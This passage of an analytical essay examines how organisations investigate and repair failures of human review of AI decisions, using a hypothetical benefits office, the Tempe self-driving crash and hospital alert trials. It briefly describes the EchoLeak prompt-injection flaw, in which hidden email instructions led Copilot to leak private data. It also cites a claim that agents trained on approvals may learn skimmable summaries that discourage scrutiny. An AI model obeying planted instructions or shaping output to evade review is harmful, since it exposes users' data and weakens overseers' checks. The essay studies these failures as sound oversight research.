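The benefits office can make the same comparison. Suppose a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal without opening the payslips, and the claimant loses their home. In the investigation, the unopened payslips will look like negligence. The manager should check how often reviewers skip the payslips in similar cases that nobody complains about. If they skip them in 80% of those cases, the reviewer was following the office's usual practice, and disciplining one person would leave that practice in place.

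### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who supervise automated systems can serve a purpose similar to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the technology and the company behind it escape most of the damage.

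In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, but the first sentence of its probable cause finding mentions only the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The finding then lists poor risk assessment and oversight by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group as contributing factors.

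The nearest person can still be at fault under Elish's idea, but it gives investigators a reason to keep looking after they find that person. The operator had a clear duty, the means to carry it out and probably enough time. But ATG had designed a car that depended on her attention in an emergency, and it then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't paying attention.

The intern in New Jersey may be another example. Neals's letter describes in some detail how the intern broke the rules of the judge's chambers and the law school, but devotes much less space to how the draft reached the docket. The intern's research could mislead the public only because someone published the draft.

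### Do different investigators find the same causes?

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators. Each manual is based on some idea of how accidents happen, and this idea influences which facts investigators collect and which causes they report. In Tempe, an investigator using HFACS would look for and find failures of supervision, while one using CAST would look for and find missing feedback. Both would be right, but their methods would have partly determined which causes they found.

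MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns investigators about a related trap it calls "root cause seduction". Believing that an accident has a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, so they fix one symptom after another without fixing the process that produces them. An investigator who expects to find a single cause is likely to stop too early.

Even investigators who use the same method may disagree. Researchers test HFACS by giving several people the same accident reports and comparing the categories they choose. Simple percentages can flatter the method, because coders agree on some cases by chance. Many studies therefore use Cohen's kappa:

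kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 70% of causes and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System*, tested a version of HFACS that the Australian Defence Force had adapted. In three studies at an air traffic control unit, they compared several coders with one another, a coder with the original analysts, and coders with their own earlier choices. Agreement was low in all three studies, for both broad and detailed categories. They concluded that this version was unreliable for analysing incidents at the unit level.

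Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) replied with a review of 14 papers, *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. Most of the papers reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher when coders had more training and used the categories with few changes. Wiegmann and Shappell invented HFACS, so they had a stake in the result. Their explanation is still plausible, since the Australian version differed from the original. But an office that adapted HFACS to AI oversight would also change the categories, so it could not assume that the better results applied to its version.

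Agreement between coders also does not show that they found every cause. HFACS studies often start from causes that accident investigators have already recorded. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), for example, applied the system to past airline accidents in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. If the original investigator never asked about the software, two coders can agree on every recorded cause and both miss the software's role.

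The benefits office could have two people investigate the same harmful decision separately, one using HFACS and the other using CAST, and then compare their findings. Any causes that only one of them finds would show what the other method tends to miss, though both could still agree on a wrong cause.

### Which records an investigation needs

The operator in Tempe told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it and that it had displayed nothing requiring a response. The camera showed where she was looking, and the streaming service's records showed what was playing. Without these records, the investigators might have blamed the tablet for distracting her and recommended a new screen.

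ATG also kept no record of video checks that found no violation. The 18 violations it recorded could have come from 20 checks or 2,000, so nobody could tell whether phone use was almost universal or rare. An office that audits its reviewers should also record the checks that find nothing.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records would help to explain harm involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web or making purchases. They recommend three kinds:

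- Activity logs, with the instructions and information the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and the times.
- System documentation, including the exact version of the model and a log of changes to it.
- Information about the tools the agent used, such as what they allowed it to do, their state before and after, and any errors.

*Visibility into AI Agents* had already argued in January 2024 that activity logs help investigators trace harm to its source and connect an agent's behaviour to particular users' choices. Ezell and colleagues add a way to choose among possible causes. They divide an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision and action, which roughly match a human reviewer's stages of looking, recognising and rejecting.

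Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information. They could not determine from public reports whether the assistant had failed to tell the instructions from a genuine request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators face the same problem when a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation and nothing shows whether the reviewer noticed the error.

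To answer that question, the benefits office needs records of the AI and also needs to know what the reviewer saw, when they saw it and what they could have done about it.

| Question | Records to keep | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer see? | The screen as it appeared, the documents then in the file, and the versions of the AI, the screen and the instructions | Whether the payslip was missing or the reviewer overlooked it |
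| When did they see it? | The times when the case arrived, the reviewer opened each document, decided, and the payment program acted | Whether there was still time for a correction |
| What could they do? | The options on the screen, the reviewer's permissions, and whether a supervisor was available | Whether the reviewer had the power to reject |
| What were the conditions? | The length of the queue, the hourly target, the hour of the shift and any other duties | Whether the reviewer had time to look |
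| What did they conclude? | The reviewer's own judgement and reasons, recorded at the time | Whether the reviewer recognised the error |

The office has to save the screen as the reviewer saw it, because software changes. If an update moves the payslips to the main screen in May, an investigator who opens a March case in June will see a payslip the reviewer never saw, and may conclude that the reviewer ignored it.

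Investigators need to check written reasons against the other records. Ezell and colleagues note that an AI model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and the operator's account of the tablet shows that people's explanations can be wrong too.

Investigators can use these records only if they still exist when someone complains. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store no data. If a claimant appealed against a refusal three months later, a 30-day log would be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company can extend if an investigation begins, and longer storage for uses where harm is more likely or more serious. They also suggest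 removing sensitive details from incident reports and giving fuller records only to investigators who need them, because the logs may contain private information.

Correcting a mistake can also remove evidence of it. Both judges took the faulty orders off the public docket so that nobody would rely on them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Grassley asked them to restore the originals to preserve a transparent history. The court clerks kept copies, and the faulty Mississippi order remained available as an attachment to a later motion. An office that corrects a wrong refusal should likewise keep the original recommendation, the reviewer's approval and the correction as separate entries for investigators.

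## When is it enough to repair one part, and when must the whole process change?

Once the manager of the benefits office has found a likely fault, repairing that part alone is usually a better first step than redesigning the whole process, because it costs little, takes effect soon and is easy to undo. It also tests the diagnosis. If the office shows the payslips on the review screen to help reviewers recognise errors and the catch rate doesn't change, the main fault is probably somewhere else. A complete redesign doesn't test the diagnosis in this way. After the Tempe crash, Uber's test-car division changed so much at once that nobody could tell which change had helped.

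### How to test a repair

The manager should first write down which measure she expects to change and by how much. Otherwise, she might notice only the measures that happen to improve. Suppose she expects the payslips to raise the probability of recognition from 0.5 to 0.7. The catch rate should then rise from about 41% to 57%, while routing and payment stay as they were. False rejections should not increase, because reviewers would have better evidence, not just a lower threshold.

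She then shows the payslips in a random half of the cases and seeds both halves with the same kinds of error. At 16 seeded errors a day, she would have about 185 in each half after 23 working days, enough for a nearly 90% chance of detecting a 16-point improvement. A course that raised recognition only to 0.55 would add four points to the catch rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, she would need about 4,700 seeded errors, which would take more than a year. The office can therefore confirm a large improvement quickly, but may have to judge a small one by its cost and plausibility.

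A training course also changes the reviewer, so the office can't apply it to only half the cases. It would have to train some reviewers and not others, and a manager with only two reviewers would learn little from that.

A successful repair can overload the next stage. Reviewers now reject about 18 recommendations a day, 16 of them wrong and two right. Using the new screen in every case, they would reject about 25. If the supervisor can confirm only 20 a day, the backlog would reach about 94 after 20 working days, and each new rejection would then wait nearly five days. The catch rate would rise as predicted, but many corrections would arrive too late.

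Comparing the two halves of the trial would not reveal this. With the new screen used in only half the cases, reviewers would reject about 21 a day, barely more than the supervisor can handle, and any delay would affect both halves equally. The manager therefore also has to follow rejections through to payment and compare the delays with those from before the trial.

### Fewer and better medication alerts

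Hospitals have tested many repairs of this kind on software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Here the software checks the doctor, but a doctor who dismisses a warning unread is much like a reviewer who approves a case unread. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the warnings are minor. Telling doctors to take every warning seriously would therefore mostly waste their time.

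Researchers in the Netherlands removed minor warnings instead. They had asked intensive care doctors and pharmacists to judge the possible alerts, and the group considered only 62% clinically relevant, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Nine intensive care units then switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among the trial's 9,887 patients, those treated under the new system received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses, compared with 35.6 for the others.

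That is a reduction of 26%, but adjusting for differences between units and patients lowers it to 12%, with a margin of error from 5% to 18%. Raw counts would have made the repair look about twice as effective. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

Only five of the nine units had used such alerts before, so the repair added warnings in the other four. The trial therefore does not isolate the effect of showing fewer warnings. Its main measure also counted only high-risk combinations, so it could not detect harm from lower-risk combinations that no longer set off a warning.

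At NYU Langone Health in New York, rewording an alert about flu vaccination hardly changed the number of alerts. The hospital tested the new wording in a quick randomised trial inside the patient record system, showing staff the old alert for some patients and the reworded one for others. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* summarises the results. The team then removed the button for dismissing the alert and stopped showing it in areas where patients undergo procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and staff ordered vaccinations as often as before. It was essential to measure vaccination orders as well as alerts, because switching the alert off would have reduced the number of alerts to zero.

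Ranking alerts by severity may help too, but the evidence is weaker. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Staff accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital that ranked its alerts, compared with 34% at the other. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, such as what a doctor had to do to override a warning.

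Some alerts have no effect. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a trial in 28 American clinics that compared a redesigned alert with a commercial one. Partway through, the researchers could not find any case in which the commercial alert had changed a prescription.

### Repairs that fail or cause new problems

A stronger alert can prevent one kind of error and cause another. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of an alert for doctors who ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take both. Pharmacists already telephoned doctors who ordered the two together. The new alert blocked the order until the doctor called the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type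 of pneumonia.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert or the usual telephone call. They counted it as a success if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of similar orders in the other group. The effect declined after the first three months, so a short trial would have exaggerated it.

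The researchers also checked for unintended effects every month. They found that four of the 52 patients the alerts concerned, about one in 13, had missed or waited for a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says that none of the four came to harm, but the ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the other group without it.

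Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether the alert did more good than harm, because finding out would have required a further review of patients who received both drugs. The benefits office would face the same question if it blocked every refusal until a supervisor agreed. Fewer claimants might wrongly lose support, but more might wait too long for a decision, so the office would have to count both groups.

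A repair can also fail to have its intended effect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, because the system's controls might not prevent misuse. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, then opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. In NHTSA's preliminary tests with the camera covered, the fix made no difference to how warnings to the driver began. NHTSA also listed 20 crashes of cars with the fix installed, but some crashes would happen even with a good fix. The warning tests are more direct evidence, although they apply only when the camera is covered.

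### Accidents in which every part works

Looking for a faulty part may be a mistake if no part is faulty. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way. The spacecraft's legs produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software registered the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss, because both already worked as specified.

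The benefits office has a similar problem in the timing of the supervisor's confirmations and the payment program's collections.

But people can also find and change an interaction. Leveson herself writes that preventing such accidents requires identifying and eliminating or reducing unsafe interactions. To fix the one in the office, the supervisor only has to confirm rejections before the noon collection.

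Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply similarly to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so closely linked that trouble spreads quickly. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because engineers can loosen the links. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. The benefits office could likewise hold every refusal for a day before it takes effect, so that the exact hour of a rejection would matter less.

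Dulac and colleagues also warn that extra safeguards can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

However, the reply to Leveson can become true by definition. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), a commentary on her work, interprets her as believing that accidents always result from design errors. On that view, if the design counts as a part, every accident has a faulty part, and the reply no longer helps anyone choose between repair and redesign. It is more useful to ask how many things would have to change together to remove the interaction. In the office, only the meeting time would have to change, but elsewhere the software, the staffing and the law might all have to change.

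Gradual change is harder to locate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed a generic AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. It found that ordinary variation in daily work could slowly weaken safeguards without any distinct failure. Reviewers would check each code change, but the published frameworks used in the analysis don't assign anyone to check how the changes add up.

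In the benefits office, the manager might exempt one more kind of small claim from review every month, each time for a good reason, until half of all errors were in claims that nobody reviewed. No single exemption would be the fault, so an investigator who looked only at the latest one would miss the problem. The office could still fix it by having someone track the total. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that other analysts could produce a different list of hazards.

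### Tasks that people may be unable to do

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raises a different objection based on his survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, similarly warns that human oversight can lead both the organisation and the people affected to wrongly assume that the system will always work reliably.

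In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor advice from an algorithm, even though they had received an explanation of how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

One can reply that what people can do depends on conditions that an organisation can change. Requiring written reasons, for example, helped students reject an AI model's flawed suggestions. A reviewer who misses an error in 72 seconds, with the payslip in another program, might catch it with more time and a better screen. It is therefore too early to say that reviewers cannot do a task if nobody has tested them in good conditions.

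But better conditions do not always help enough. The Greek teachers corrected only part of a wrong grade even with the right answers in front of them, and answering first did not protect physicians from the AI's wrong advice. In such cases, the task itself may limit how well people can review. Green's point about false reassurance also applies while an office is still looking for a repair, since claimants gain nothing from a check that everyone wrongly believes works. He would require agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A test with seeded errors could supply some of that evidence.

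### Loss of skill

Reviewers who can do the task now may lose the ability later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it requires. As agents take over the work, people get less practice at it and pay less attention, so they approve more without real scrutiny. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny even more.

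The paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiment. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but brain connectivity is not a measure of how well people catch errors. A more relevant study, reported in Scientific American, found that the abilities of endoscopists in Poland appeared to decline after they started using AI. The comparison is over time, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.

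The benefits office could detect a loss of skill by having reviewers decide some past claims without AI every few months. If their sensitivity fell, the repair would be more practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, along with rotation, breaks and planted errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares reviewers to pilots, who have to fly regularly without autopilot. Reviewers hired after the AI arrived may never have had the skill, so they would first need to learn to decide claims unaided.

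This answers part of the argument, but it also shows that a new screen could pass a 23-day test and still cause reviewers to lose skill over three years. If it highlighted the important line of every payslip, for example, they might catch more errors at first and gradually forget how to find that line themselves. The office would have to repeat its tests for as long as it used the screen. If the supplier trained its AI on the reviewers' approvals, the office would also have to change what data it shared. Mitchell and colleagues do not believe any single measure is enough.

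### When the records cannot identify the fault

When several faults occur together, repairing any one of them alone may achieve almost nothing. Suppose reviewers miss errors about part-time income because the payslips are in another program and nobody has told them about a new rule. The table shows the share of these errors they would catch, depending on which faults are repaired.

| | No reminder of the new rule | Reminder on the screen |
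|---|---|---|
| Payslips in a separate program | 10% | 12% |
| Payslips on the main screen | 13% | 60% |

A manager who tested each repair separately would see gains of two or three points and might abandon both. She needs a factorial design, a trial that tests all four combinations of the two repairs. With 370 seeded errors, each combination would get about 92, easily enough to reveal a gain of 50 points. But each additional suspected fault doubles the number of combinations. Five faults would produce 32 combinations with about 12 errors each, too few to judge any of them.

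One fault can also hide another. Suppose the ten errors a day that skip review all concern self-employed claimants, whose accounts the reviewers never learned to read. If the office sends these cases to the reviewers and they catch one error in ten, the overall catch rate falls from 41% to 34%. The repair would seem to have made reviewers worse, even though the correction rate has risen from 31% to 33%. The office could have found the second fault in advance by seeding errors of this kind into the reviewers' queue.

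Sometimes the same records fit two explanations. Mitchell and colleagues note that if people disagree with an AI agent less and less, they may be giving in to it or the agent may be improving. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office used to reject 16 wrong recommendations a day and now reject eight. The AI may be making half as many errors while the reviewers catch the same share as before, or it may be making as many as ever while they catch half the share they used to. An audit or a set of seeded errors would show which is happening in this office, but some organisations have no right answers to compare with. For example, a company rarely learns how the job applicants it turned away would have performed.

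An office that cannot identify the cause can still choose a repair that would help with either possible cause. Showing payslips on the main screen could help both reviewers who never open them and reviewers who open them too late. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. Similarly, the benefits office could limit the harm of a wrong refusal, whatever caused it, by paying provisional support to claimants who appeal.

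### When to redesign

If each repair passes its own test but the correction rate stays at about 31%, the failure is probably moving from one stage to the next. For instance, better recognition may overload the supervisor, and extra supervisors may slow the payments. After two or three such results, the manager has good reason to change several parts together, although no fixed number of repairs proves that a redesign is necessary.

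Redesign is also sensible if reviewers fail under good conditions. The manager can test this by giving experienced reviewers plenty of time, all the documents and full authority to reject, and measuring their sensitivity on seeded errors. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, and reviewers use the best possible threshold. The table shows how much harm reviewing 1,000 recommendations would prevent, after subtracting the harm from the reviewers' false rejections. One unit is the harm done by one false rejection.

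| Sensitivity (d') in good conditions | Harm prevented if 5% are wrong | Harm prevented if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | About 120 | About 2 |
| 2.55 | About 360 | About 50 |

At 50 cases an hour, reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes 20 hours. If 1% of them are wrong and sensitivity is 1.10, the review prevents about as much harm as avoiding two false rejections would, so the time would be better used elsewhere. A check can stop being worthwhile because the AI has improved, even if the reviewers are no worse than before.

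A redesign can keep people in the process. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish between auditing an AI agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. The benefits office could stop approving recommendations one by one and use the time to audit a random sample thoroughly, provided it could still reverse wrong decisions before they did serious harm. Dulac and colleagues consider eliminating a hazard more effective than adding protection against it. If the AI keeps counting one-off payments as monthly wages, the office could also correct that calculation, which may achieve more than any new check.

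### Replacing the human check

If an automated check catches more errors than reviewers do, without more false rejections, the case for using it is strong. Its accuracy does not drop over a shift, it can cover the 200 recommendations a day that now skip review, and it costs little per case. Keeping a weak human check mainly for reassurance would leave claimants with more wrong decisions.

There are also good reasons to keep people involved. An automated check that uses the same income figure as the AI may repeat the AI's mistakes, whereas a person can telephone the employer. If the office no longer employs people who can decide a claim, it will struggle to audit the check or take over when the check fails. The law may also prevent the office from replacing people entirely. The World Economic Forum's article explains that EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly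 affect people, and that regulators expect any human involvement to be meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues support using automated checks to supplement human review on questions that do not require judgement.

Before deciding, the office could run the automated check for a month without acting on its results. The manager would then audit the cases in which the check and the reviewers disagreed, since only those can show which is more accurate. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automated check was right in nearly all of the disagreements, but such a one-sided result may be unusual. If the reviewers in the benefits office were right in many of the disagreements, using both would catch more errors than either alone. The office would also need to audit some recommendations that both had approved, because the check and the reviewers could be making the same mistakes.
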